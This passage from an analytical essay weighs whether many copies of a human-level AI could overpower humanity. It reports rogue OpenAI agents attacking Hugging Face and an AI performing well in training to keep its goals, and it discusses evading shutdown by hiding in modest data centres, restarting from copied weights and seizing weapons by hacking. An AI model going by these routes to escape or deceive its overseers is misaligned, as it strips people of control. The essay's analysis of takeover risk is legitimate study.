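4^(1 ÷ 16) ≈ 1.09

That is 9 per cent per point, so each point provides only a little over half of what the next one requires. The staff would have had to become about nine times as productive to reach the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think even a fourfold increase is very likely an overestimate. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had seen no sustained doubling of its research pace.

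The feedback seems to be getting stronger, however. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. The figure for the latest few of the 16 points could also be much higher than the average. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows with a similar model that progress can be rapid below the threshold for self-amplifying feedback, and that feedback can cross that threshold before anybody sees progress speed up. Feedback can also become self-amplifying across a group of companies that share improvements, even if it wouldn't within any single company.

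Computing power for experiments may be the main bottleneck in AI research. Inference Magazine quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who guessed that the work would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the computing power. That means the speed of research is proportional to computing power raised to the power of 0.7. If it is also proportional to the number of researchers raised to the remaining 0.3, 100 times as many researchers would speed up the work only about fourfold. The magazine argues that if digital researchers have no better ideas than the best human ones, a company should run none of them and use the chips for experiments instead.

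OpenAI seems to disagree. It reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for its own programmers had grown 100-fold in six months. The share probably started very small, but a company short of chips wouldn't make this shift unless it thought the AI's work was worth more than the experiments it displaced. Much of AI research is programming, which takes a lot of thinking and relatively little computing. AI copies can also save computing power by finding mistakes in experiments before running them.

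Even a real acceleration might have little effect beyond computers. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce things people want. AI could improve quickly at tasks where a program can check the answer but slowly at judging people or running a factory. Some gains are also limited. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can be made at most twice as fast.

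Karnofsky's escaped AI, which starts with a few copies on rented servers, would be severely short of computing power. Any chip it used for an experiment couldn't run a copy or earn money at the same time. Copies inside a large AI company would have far more computing power, as long as the company thought the research was its own.

### From a design to a weapon

A modern army employs many people to plan operations, study photographs and intercepted messages, and work out how to get fuel and spare parts to the right place. Copies of an AI with access to the army's computers could quickly take over much of this thinking. Suppose an army owns 1,000 lorries but can run only 600 because the spare parts are in the wrong depots. Perfect logistics would put all 1,000 on the road, two thirds more than before, without building any. If only one shell in ten hits its target because nobody knows exactly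 where the targets are, better intelligence could make the same shells several times as effective.

Both gains are limited. Once every lorry runs and every shell hits, the army needs more lorries and shells, and making them takes much longer than planning how to use them. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American factories were making about 14,000 of the standard 155-millimetre artillery shells a month. The design was decades old and money was available, yet three years later they were making only about 40,000. They lacked machinery, explosives and trained workers, and a million more engineers wouldn't have changed that within the first year.

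New designs take longer. Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the US Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready in 2015. Much of that delay came from bureaucracy and changing requirements, which a hostile AI could avoid, so a wartime project is a better guide to the minimum time. In 1940 North American Aviation built the airframe of its first Mustang fighter in about 100 days, but British pilots didn't fly Mustangs in combat until May 1942. If the design had taken no time, the planes would have reached combat only a few months sooner.

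Testing accounts for part of such delays, and skipping it is risky. Before the Second World War, the US Navy saved money by hardly ever firing its new torpedo with a live warhead. During the war, submarine crews found that it ran too deep and often failed to explode, and the Navy took until late 1943 to fix the main faults. An AI could do more of its testing in simulation, but a simulation contains only what its designers already know, and the torpedo failed for reasons the torpedo's designers hadn't known about.

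Small drones show how short the delay can be for simpler weapons. Ukraine made a few thousand in 2022 and more than a million in 2024, largely from existing civilian parts. Drones could also reduce the delay from training people. An army needs months to train a good pilot, but once one copy of an AI could fly a drone well, the AI could run as many pilots as its chips allowed. But Ukraine had thousands of workshops, open borders to its west and no need to hide what it was making. People also still have to charge the drones, load them and carry them to the front.

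Programs for attacking computers are the clearest exception. They need no manufacturing once the code is written, they can be copied with almost no effort, and an attacker can test them privately on its own machines. Thinking is almost the only input, so this is where copies of an AI would gain most from their numbers. An attack could give the AI control of some existing lorries and shells, though it would not produce new ones. An AI short of factories would therefore do better to seize weapons than to make them, and its chances would depend on how many weapons and supplies a computer can control.

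### One cheap, decisive technology

All this concerns the average case, but an attacker might need only one technology that was cheap to make and that people couldn't counter in time. A bottleneck in building fighter planes would then be irrelevant. MacAskill and Moorhouse list biological weapons, drone swarms and weapons nobody has yet imagined among the dangers that very fast technological progress could bring.

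People sometimes overlook powerful ideas that are within reach. Amodei gives the example of CRISPR, which is part of the immune system of bacteria. Scientists had known of it since the 1980s, but they took about 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He thinks that a small number of such discoveries account for most progress in biology, and that a larger number of talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. A large population of AI copies could search published research for other ideas that everyone has missed.

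The atomic bomb, the best-known decisive weapon, was expensive to develop. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. The project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its height. Most of the money went on plants to produce fissile material rather than on working out how to build a bomb. Governments have since spent decades and enormous sums looking for military advantages, but they haven't found, or at least haven't used, a weapon that would let a small group with ordinary equipment defeat everyone else. That is some evidence that such weapons are rare or very hard to find, though they might need more thinking than governments have been able to buy.

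Suppose a candidate technology has to pass five tests. It must be physically possible, human-level thinkers must be able to work it out, the AI must be able to get the materials and labour quietly, it must work without a trial that people would notice, and people must be unable to recover from it. If the technology has an independent 50 per cent chance of passing each test, it has about a 3 per cent chance of passing all five.

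0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

An AI could consider many candidates, however. With 20 independent ones, the chance that at least one passes rises to about 47 per cent.

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 47% (using the unrounded 3.1 per cent)

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people disagree. The danger seems remote to someone who pictures one weapon and serious to someone who pictures a long list of possibilities. The second view depends heavily on the candidates succeeding or failing independently. If the AI can't get laboratory work done without anyone asking questions, all the candidates that need a laboratory fail together, so having 20 of them is little better than having one.

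More copies of the AI would help with the first two tests, since they could examine thousands of ideas and discard the poor ones on paper. They would help less with getting materials without being noticed, and perhaps not at all with predicting whether something would work the first time. Better judgement might improve those predictions, but the advantage would then come from being cleverer than people, not from numbers.

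The AI would also have to survive its own attack. If its weapon killed or scattered the people who run power stations, the copies would soon lose power too, unless the AI already had machines that could do those people's jobs. It could instead threaten to use the weapon unless people kept the electricity on. But the threat would work only if people believed it, and they might not believe in a weapon that nobody had seen used.

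## What do humans have on their side?

Copies of an AI would need people to keep the electricity on, at least at first. People also have numbers, weapons, laws and AI systems of their own. How much these would help would depend on how early people noticed the danger and how much control they had already given to AI.

### Numbers

About 5 billion of the world's 8 billion people are of working age. If existing chips can support tens of millions of digital workers, working-age people outnumber them by about a hundred to one. They would at first outnumber even the several hundred million copies in Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay. People can also do things that copies can't, such as stand guard at a substation.

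Few of those people would take part in a fight, though. Most would have to go on growing food, nursing patients and looking after children. If one working-age person in a hundred joined, that would be 50 million people, about as many as the digital workers. The world's armed forces have over 20 million active members, but governments have organised them mainly to fight one another. People might not even agree that there was a threat, just as many doubted that Covid-19 was dangerous while it was filling hospitals.

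Humanity's numbers are better protection against extinction. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team began with the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for AI to kill everyone. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove it, using nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate damage to the climate. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, they concluded that AI could cause human extinction but that this would be extremely difficult. They thought nuclear war and climate change were unlikely to cause extinction and considered pandemics a bigger threat.

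A disease that reached everyone on Earth and killed 99.99 per cent of them would still leave 800,000 people alive. To kill everyone, the AI would then have to find the survivors. According to the RAND team, it would also need to be able to survive without people, control the relevant physical systems, and have enough human help to carry out the plan without anyone exposing it.

But an AI can overpower people without killing them all, and 800,000 scattered survivors could not retake the world's data centres. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats extinction and permanent loss of control as separate outcomes that need separate arguments. RAND's findings are a good reason to doubt extinction, but they provide little evidence about whether AI could subjugate people.

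### The off switch

A hundred million copies would run in a fairly small number of buildings. Epoch AI counted 3.4 million Blackwell chips at the end of 2025, about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. These would fill roughly 47,000 racks of 72 chips. At about 120 kilowatts a rack, they would draw 5.7 gigawatts, as much as five or six large nuclear reactors produce. A big data centre is hard to hide because it needs heavy power lines and a lot of cooling equipment. If the electricity company cut it off, its batteries would last for minutes and its diesel generators typically for a day or two, after which every copy in the building would stop.

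People also make the replacement parts. The most advanced chips come from a handful of factories, which depend on thousands of suppliers and on staff with years of training. If a tenth of an AI's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone in under seven years. Pumps and transformers might fail sooner. So an AI that seized the world's existing machines would still need human workers for years, unless robots could do their jobs.

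Cutting the power only works if people know where the copies are. By the earlier estimates for medium and long inputs, one rack running a model like Kimi K2.6 could support about 100 to 14,000 digital workers. A site with a hundred racks could hold 10,000 to 1.4 million and would use about 12 megawatts, as much as 10,000 American homes. An electricity company would notice a customer of that size, but many ordinary data centres are larger, so it would have no reason to suspect that this one was Karnofsky's "AI headquarters".

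Switching off the machines also leaves the weights intact. A model with a trillion weights can fit on a pocket-sized disk, so one surviving copy and some rented chips would be enough to restart it. A lasting shutdown would need data centre owners in many countries to act together, and any country that kept its data centres running would benefit from the others shutting down.

People would also have to know they were under attack, and by what. In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, ran exercises about a sudden loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. According to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the exercises showed that existing monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do.

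In July 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained an attack by OpenAI's agents, relying substantially on its own AI-based defences. But when it reported the attack to the FBI, it didn't know who or what was responsible, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's commentary *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). Hugging Face could block the agents from its own servers but couldn't switch them off, and OpenAI, which could, didn't yet know about the attack.

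Even people who suspected an attack might hesitate because of the cost. Suppose that switching off AI data centres for a week would cost $10 billion and that a successful attack would do $100 trillion of damage, roughly a year of the world's output. Then a shutdown is worth it whenever the chance of an attack is above:

$10 billion ÷ $100 trillion = 0.01%

If the economy came to depend on AI so heavily that the same week cost $1 trillion, the threshold would rise to 1 per cent. Both thresholds are low, so a perfectly rational government would still act on quite weak evidence. Real officials would probably want far stronger evidence, because they would take the blame for a false alarm and might get no credit for preventing an attack.

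### Intelligence and power

In the 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think people who worry about superintelligence should focus on an AI's power, meaning its ability to change its environment, rather than its capability. A model has little effect on the world until somebody turns it into a product, users learn to work with it, and organisations and laws adapt to it. Each of these stages takes time, and people can intervene at any of them.

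An AI can't speed up most of this by improving its own design, because the obstacles lie outside the AI. That is why Narayanan and Kapoor pay little attention to AI speeding up AI research, which some other forecasters consider decisive. On a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Kapoor argued that even capable systems can't wield power in the real world until people and institutions make choices that let them.

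Ordinary rules and habits would put many obstacles in an AI's way. A copy of an AI can't own a warehouse, and a bank won't open an account for it without somebody's identity documents. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. They regard this as a warning about how slowly institutions change, but in a conflict the old technology might help humans, since an AI would find it hard to seize equipment that isn't connected to a modern network.

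Institutions can protect an AI too. If a human ally rented the warehouse, the police might need a warrant to search it, and the ally's lawyers could contest any order to shut it down. Many procedures also depend on people not using them very often. If an office can handle 1,000 appeals a week and copies of an AI start sending it 10,000, after ten weeks it would have a backlog of 90,000, or 90 weeks of work. A review from the technology publisher O'Reilly criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor for only touching on such risks of scale, where AI does things in greater volume and at greater speed than ever before possible.

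Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control an AI without first giving it the right aims, and that this isn't particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. The July attack partly supports them, because ordinary monitoring might well have caught it. But the attack also shows that even one of the best-funded AI companies in the world can lack an easy precaution when it's needed.

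A bigger difficulty is that people can give up these limits. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their view is as much a prescription as a prediction. In the future they describe, as summarised by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), people and organisations keep most of the control, and supervising AI becomes a growing share of people's work. But supervision can become a formality. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the EA Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to make most of the decisions now made by a chief executive like Apple's Tim Cook, though its author worries about having misunderstood him. A chief executive who approved whatever the AI proposed would still have the legal power to refuse but might no longer know when to use it.

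### Does planning far ahead help?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that AI would gain much from being a better strategist. They distinguish short-term AI from long-term AI. Short-term AI does work that people can check when it is finished, such as designing a bridge or writing a program. Long-term AI pursues strategies that take years, and nobody can be confident in such a strategy until it has been tried. Barak and Edelman accept that somebody may build long-term AI, but its opponents would be people helped by short-term AI. They therefore compare a firm run entirely by AI with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers.

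Barak and Edelman don't expect the first firm to have much of an advantage, because the world is too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. A powerful computer can greatly improve a weather forecast for next week but not one for a particular day next year. They find a similar pattern in the test scores of Swedish men entering the army. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, heads of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. If leadership depended mainly on processing information, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent, about 3 standard deviations above average.

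The Swedish figures are weak evidence about AI because they cover a narrow range of ability, and people become mayors for many reasons besides being good at planning. A reader of the essay also objected that an AI would need only one long-range plan that worked. And much of a takeover might consist of short-term tasks that Barak and Edelman expect AI to do extremely well, such as breaking into computers. The AI could then wait for a good opportunity, which takes more patience than foresight.

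Barak and Edelman also argued that AI would be hard to train for long plans. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of ruining the plan, a plan with 1,000 steps works about once in 23,000 attempts, which leaves almost no successes to train on. Developers have got further than this suggests, since agents can now finish some software tasks that take a person a week, but that is still far short of the years Barak and Edelman had in mind.

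Most of their argument addresses AI that wins by being cleverer than people, but one part supports the idea that AI could win through numbers. They compare intelligence to computing, where simple parts can perform any calculation once enough of them are connected in the right way. Past that point, the resources of the whole system matter more than the complexity of each part. They think human progress has depended more on people combining their knowledge than on individual brilliance. By the same reasoning, many copies of a roughly human-level AI could achieve a great deal if they had enough resources.

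Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A hostile AI might not need either advantage. For example, it could pay a landlord well for a warehouse, and as far as the landlord could tell, he would be acting in his own interest.

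### AI on both sides

If only one developer's AI turned hostile, people could use other developers' AIs against it. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI had about 28 per cent of the combined computing power of five leading developers at the end of 2025. If all its chips ran hostile copies, the other four developers could run about two and a half times as many loyal ones, and would have the support of governments and armies.

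Karnofsky considers this a reasonable objection to many horror stories about AI and other military technology. But he argues in the Cold Takes essay that it doesn't help if the AIs have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate against them.

Much therefore depends on whether all the AIs would turn on people, or only some. Suppose each of the five developers has a 20 per cent chance of building an AI that would. If those chances are independent, the chance that all five do is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent. If the cause is a flaw in a training method that all five use, that chance could be as high as 20 per cent. Developers do use similar methods and copy one another's ideas, so full independence is unlikely. But hostile AIs from different companies might want different things and have trouble trusting one another. The July attack doesn't settle this, because all the agents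 belonged to OpenAI.

People would also need to know which of their AI systems were loyal. One reply to *AI will change the world but won't take it over by playing* on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, points out that an AI with almost any long-term goal has a reason to do well in training, because otherwise the training might change that goal. Good work would therefore not prove that an AI working as an engineer was loyal, since even one that seemed interested only in its current task could be waiting to pursue a long-term goal.

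Barak and Edelman suggest a kind of help that requires less trust. Short-term AI could write software along with a mathematical proof that the software meets its security requirements. Checking such a proof is much easier than finding it, and a simple program can do it, so people wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote it. The proof would cover only the written requirements, and it wouldn't stop an employee from giving away a password. But attackers could no longer rely on finding the kinds of flaws the proof ruled out, however many AI copies they used.

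### Would a stronger AI have reasons to hold back?

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) considers what might happen if the AI were much stronger than people. He imagines an AI that cares nothing for human welfare and wants people's zinc to make paperclips. It can buy the zinc or steal it. He works through four situations, each worse for people than the one before.

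In the first, people can still punish the AI, for example by limiting its electricity. The threat is credible only if the punishment would cost people less than tolerating the theft. Thompson compares this to the way societies put up with some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much. An AI could exploit this by keeping each theft small. If a shutdown costs $10 billion, nobody will order one over a theft of $5 billion, and the AI could steal that much a hundred times. To deter it, people would have to notice the pattern and respond to the thefts as a whole.

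In the second situation, punishment doesn't work, but there are rival AIs of equal strength, and people can move some of their production to a less greedy one. In the third, they can't leave. Even then, an AI that takes everything will get less later, because people will have no reason to produce more than they must. Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything once, s what it can take in each later year, and T what it would get every year from a moderate tax. It does better to tax if its patience, meaning the value it puts on zinc next year as a fraction of zinc now, is at least:

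(S − T) ÷ (S − s)

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the result is 60 ÷ 90, or two thirds. An AI that values next year's zinc at more than two thirds of this year's will choose the tax. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because software with backups has no natural lifespan.

That argument is more convincing for an AI in secure control than for one that people might still defeat. Suppose an AI values next year's zinc at 95 per cent of this year's, but sees a 40 per cent chance each year that people will overthrow it. With that risk included, next year's zinc is worth only 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 times as much to it as this year's, so it does better to take everything now. Human resistance could therefore make a stronger AI harsher, unless the resistance had a good chance of succeeding.

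In the last situation, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything. People could respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing. A patient enough AI would then pay for zinc before people produced it. Like a strike, holding back production works only if everyone holds out, and the AI can offer a good price to whoever gives in first.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if punishment, escape and patience all fail. But the second and third situations also require the AI to want what people produce. He suggests that even a stronger AI might leave zinc production to people because its time was better spent on harder work. That holds only while people's output is worth more to the AI than the land and energy they use. Thompson only briefly discusses an AI that needs nothing from people. He suggests people might pay it to limit the harm it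 does, but it is hard to see what they could pay with.

He also counts living under an AI that taxes people or owns them as slaves as avoiding catastrophe, though by Karnofsky's standard those people would already have lost.

### What changes as AI spreads

Wider use of AI would weaken several of these protections. A shutdown would be more disruptive, and people would find it harder to check so many systems. Strikes would be less of a threat once robots could maintain power stations and data centres. People would also forget how to manage without AI. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, and most customers had power within about six hours. Staff who had never run the network without software might not be able to do that.

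Other protections would last longer. People would still be spread across the world, and AI copies would still need chips and electricity. Offline backups would remain out of an AI's reach as long as somebody kept making them. Provably secure software could become more common as AI got better at writing it.

The balance of power could shift either way. More organisations would have AI to defend them, but most might buy it from the same developer. Buying from several developers would cost more, and it wouldn't help if their models shared a flaw.

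## Are countries, companies and conquests good comparisons?

No AI has ever tried to overpower humanity, so both sides of the debate look for precedents. Sceptics point to companies, which pool thousands of minds and haven't taken over the world. Amodei compares many copies of an AI to a country. Others look at the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the sixteenth century, in which a few hundred men brought down empires of millions.

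### Companies

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks the usual argument for AI takeover proves too much, because replacing "AI system" with "corporation" leads to a false conclusion. Companies pursue goals that differ from what people in general want, and nobody knows how to give a company exactly the right ones. A big company can also do far more than any individual. By the same reasoning, companies should be about to take control of the future from humanity. They do cause problems, but people and other organisations mostly keep them in check.

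She expects people to reply that companies are made of humans, who can restrain them, or that companies aren't smart or coherent enough. She answers that people making the argument about AI should then say which of these differences matters. She was writing about AI somewhat more capable than the best humans, but her objection is stronger against the human-level version of the argument, because a company is already very close to a large group of human-level minds working together.

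One difference is that AI copies could outnumber any company's staff. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about 2.1 million staff, or one in every 4,000 people on Earth. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers on OpenAI's chips would be more than three times that workforce, and Karnofsky's several hundred million copies would be over a hundred times. The record of companies is therefore decent evidence about what a few million copies could do, but poor evidence about hundreds of millions.

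A company can't copy its best engineer, and its staff can also refuse orders, leave or talk to a journalist. If Walmart's chief executive ordered them to seize the local power stations, most would refuse because their families need the electricity, and somebody would call the police. Even in ordinary business, departments compete for money and managers want promotion.

Some of these differences would remain even if a company owned the copies and watched them closely. The AI could still be copied, although the owner would decide how many copies to run. The copies would also still share an aim, if training had given them one, since watching them doesn't change it. The lack of whistleblowers would matter less, because an owner can read everything its copies write, while an employer can't read its staff's thoughts. But that helps only if someone reads what the copies write. OpenAI had records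 of its agents' messages in July 2026 and still took days to notice the attack on Hugging Face.

Owned copies would also lack a company's ability to hold property, sign contracts and sue. Grace points out that people would probably sell the work of AI systems and keep the proceeds, which would put the systems at a severe disadvantage in building up power. This weakens Karnofsky's third step, since the copies might earn the money while their owner decided how to spend it. Grace allows that an AI could still gain some influence through its work, for example by writing advertisements that slightly furthered its own goals as well as the client's.

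So the comparison with companies is fairly reassuring about AI copies whose owner supervises them, but much less so about copies that have escaped or whose owner has stopped checking.

*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace on the EA Forum, argues for looking at governments instead of companies, because the worst risks should come from the most powerful organisations, and the governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any company. That seems right. Governments have conquered their neighbours and killed millions of their own citizens, so groups of human-level minds can overpower other people. No government has overpowered everybody, partly because other governments fought back.

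### A country without land

Amodei makes the same kind of comparison with governments. He says people rightly worried that Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union might dominate the world, so it stands to reason that a much more capable "country" of AI could do so too.

But these countries were dangerous largely because of things a data centre lacks. Germany in 1940 had coal mines, steelworks, farms and an army of millions, and it could conscript its citizens. An invader had to cross hundreds of miles of defended land, while police with a warrant could enter a data centre. In the First World War, Germany held out against a British naval blockade for over four years, though a great many civilians died, whereas a data centre without mains power would last a day or two.

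Unlike a country, a model can move, because its weights fit on a disk. Copies may already be working inside other countries' banks, ministries and electricity companies. In this respect they would be less like a country than like a huge spy service, which has little land or industry of its own but has people in many offices. Spy services have helped overthrow governments, usually by finding local people who already wanted to do so.

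### Does the bigger side win?

Karnofsky's argument relies on the copies rivalling humanity in population and resources. Population is a poor guide to who wins wars. In *The Poverty of Statistics*, Ludvík looked at nine conflicts between great powers over about 160 years. The side with the larger peacetime army won only four, and the side that spent more on its military won six. Nine cases is a very small sample, and tossing a coin would pick six or more of the winners about a quarter of the time.

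Numbers appear to matter somewhat more in a larger set of wars. The American Interest's *What Is Power* (2009) describes a study by the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft of 196 wars over two centuries, in which the side with more military strength and population won 71 per cent of the time. Weaker sides often used insurgency or guerrilla tactics. These work best against an invader who can give up and go home, so they are a better model for people resisting an AI than for an AI trying to rule people. Hidden copies of an AI might survive for years this way without getting any closer to victory.

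The political scientist Michael Beckley, in *The Power of Nations* (2018), argues that total population and total economic output (GDP) are misleading because they ignore costs. A country with a billion poor people has to feed, police and defend them before it can spend anything on influence abroad. He would subtract such costs from a country's resources. Since that is hard to do for every country, he uses a simpler measure:

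power ≈ GDP × GDP per person = GDP² ÷ population

With the same GDP, a country with fewer people scores higher. On rough estimates for 1850, China had about four times Britain's output and 15 times its population. The ratio of their scores is then:

4² ÷ 15 ≈ 1.1

Britain and China come out about equal on Beckley's measure, though Britain won easily when they fought in 1839 to 1842 and 1856 to 1860. The measure gets much closer to what happened than population or GDP does, but it still leaves out steamships and modern guns.

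The same formula can be tried on Amodei's 50 million geniuses. The United States has an output of about $30 trillion a year and 340 million people. To match its score, the geniuses would need an output of:

$30 trillion × √(50 ÷ 340) ≈ $11.5 trillion

Earning $11.5 trillion works out to $230,000 per copy, which isn't absurd for a tireless Nobel Prize winner. Merely competent copies would find it harder to earn that much, especially if their pay fell as their numbers grew. But the formula assumes that a country can turn its wealth into weapons. The copies would earn their money by selling services, the money would belong to their owners, and someone would still have to agree to sell the copies weapons. They wouldn't need food or schools, but they would need chips and electricity, nearly all of it supplied by other people. Subtracting those costs, as Beckley recommends, would make the copies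 look much weaker.

Skill matters too. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) explains that the political scientist Stephen Biddle sorted theories of victory into three groups, which credit numbers, technology or "force employment", meaning how an army uses what it has. According to *Military Power* (2005), a review of Biddle's book of the same name, he thinks force employment matters as much as the other two. Since the First World War, soldiers have had to spread out, hide and move in small groups while others fire to protect them. An army that can't do this loses soldiers too quickly to benefit from its numbers.

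This seems to favour copies in one respect, because one copy that had learned to fight well could pass on the skill to all the others, whereas 50 million untrained human volunteers might achieve very little. But a copy could not use a tactic such as taking cover until it controlled a drone or a vehicle.

According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Biddle* (2006), Biddle accepts that numbers and technology can sometimes overwhelm skill. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition's technology would probably have brought it victory whatever tactics the two sides had used. The coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000.

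### The conquistadors

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, looked for cases where a tiny force beat a huge one. AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* gives his three examples.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, against an Aztec empire of several million people. He took the emperor hostage in the imperial palace. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1520, but he came back and captured it in 1521. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers in 1532 when he seized the Inca emperor at a meeting and began giving orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers when he set out to control trade in the Indian Ocean by capturing its most important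 ports.

Kokotajlo doesn't think better weapons are enough to explain the conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. Some of Afonso's enemies had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo suggests that the invaders also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had practised on earlier conquests and their opponents hadn't. The invaders won even though they were only human and spent much of their time fighting one another, so an AI might not need godlike technology, or even complete unity, to win.

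A reader, Matthew Barnett, replied that the main cause was disease. Citing writers including the historian Alfred Crosby, he argued that smallpox and other European diseases wrecked American societies that had no immunity to them. An epidemic killed the Inca emperor and his heir a few years before Pizarro arrived, which led to a civil war. Europeans didn't conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had no better technology than the Incas. Africans already had some immunity to these diseases.

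Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Afonso's success. Even if it had cut the strength of the Aztecs and Incas by 90 per cent, he said, the invaders would still have beaten societies a thousand times their size, instead of ten thousand times. Barnett thought this missed the point, because the sudden loss of most of a country's people does more than shrink it. It also kills leaders, leaves fields untended and leaves nobody sure who is in charge. Kokotajlo briefly added a caveat that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall view hadn't changed.

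The order of events in Mexico partly supports each account. Cortés had captured an emperor and won important allies before smallpox reached the capital, so disease doesn't explain how he got that far. But the Aztecs had also driven him out of the city by then, and he captured it only after the epidemic.

Cortés's allies may matter even more. AI Impacts estimates that he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors at the final assault. Many of these warriors came from Tlaxcala, a state that had fought the Aztecs for generations. It is at least as accurate to say that the Aztecs' neighbours and subjects overthrew them with Spanish help, and that the Spaniards ended up in charge. Kokotajlo doesn't deny this, and counts winning such allies as part of the invaders' skill.

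His claim that the conquistadors had few failures is less convincing. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men into Florida in 1528. Only four of them reached Spanish Mexico, eight years later. The Mapuche of southern Chile killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and stayed independent for another three centuries. Even Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513. Small forces could sometimes conquer large societies, but an observer in 1500 would have been wrong to expect any particular force to succeed.

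### The company that ruled India

The East India Company makes the good behaviour of other companies less reassuring. London merchants founded it in 1600 to buy spices. At the battle of Plassey in 1757, its commander Robert Clive had about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, and the ruler of Bengal had about 50,000. The Company won after promising the throne to Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's generals, who kept his large part of the army out of the fight. Local bankers supported the plot.

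In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the East India Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and it used them to hire more soldiers and conquer more land. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of around 200,000, nearly all Indian. This resembles the growth Karnofsky expects of AI copies, with land and taxes in place of chips and earnings.

Supervision was also poor. A letter from London could take six months to reach Calcutta, and the directors often learned of a war after their employees had started it. They disliked many of these wars because of the expense. An owner can check on AI copies in seconds, but only if the owner understands what the copies are doing.

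The Company is an imperfect example of a firm acting alone, because it had a royal charter, and British warships and regiments helped it fight. Parliament tightened its control over the Company from 1773 onwards. The Company's conquests took about a century, because it had to deal with one Indian state after another. It had become powerful by ruling through other people, which left it vulnerable if they rebelled. In 1857 much of its largest army, in Bengal, did so, and the Company survived only with the help of British troops and the Indian soldiers who stayed loyal. The British government took over its territory in 1858.

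### How much skill makes up for numbers?

Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, worked out a simple answer during the First World War. Suppose two armies, A and B, can see each other and every soldier can shoot at any enemy. A soldier in army A puts enemies out of action at a rate a, and a soldier in army B does so at a rate b. Army A then loses b × B soldiers a minute, and army B loses a × A. The armies are evenly matched if they lose the same share of their soldiers each minute:

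(b × B) ÷ A = (a × A) ÷ B, so a × A² = b × B²

Under Lanchester's square law, if B has ten times as many soldiers as A, each of A's soldiers must be 100 times as effective to make the fight even. The advantage is squared because a larger army fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more people. If 1,000 soldiers fight 100 equally good ones to the end, about 995 of the 1,000 survive.

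√(1,000² − 100²) ≈ 995

The calculation changes if soldiers can't choose their targets. In a narrow pass, only the men at the front can fight, so the rest of the larger army has to wait. When guns fire blindly into a wood, they hit more people if the army hiding there is larger. In these cases the armies are evenly matched when a × A = b × B. Under this linear law, the smaller army's soldiers need to be only ten times as effective to match the larger army, and the 1,000 would lose 100 soldiers instead of five. Armies that hide well, as Biddle recommends, force their enemies to fire blindly more often, so numbers should matter less when two such armies fight.

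Real battles rarely follow either law closely, because armies retreat, surrender and run out of ammunition. The laws also apply only to those who can fight, so a million AI copies with a thousand armed drones have the strength of a thousand drones. Neither law fits computer attacks, since defenders can't shoot the copies looking for flaws, and one flaw may be enough to get in.

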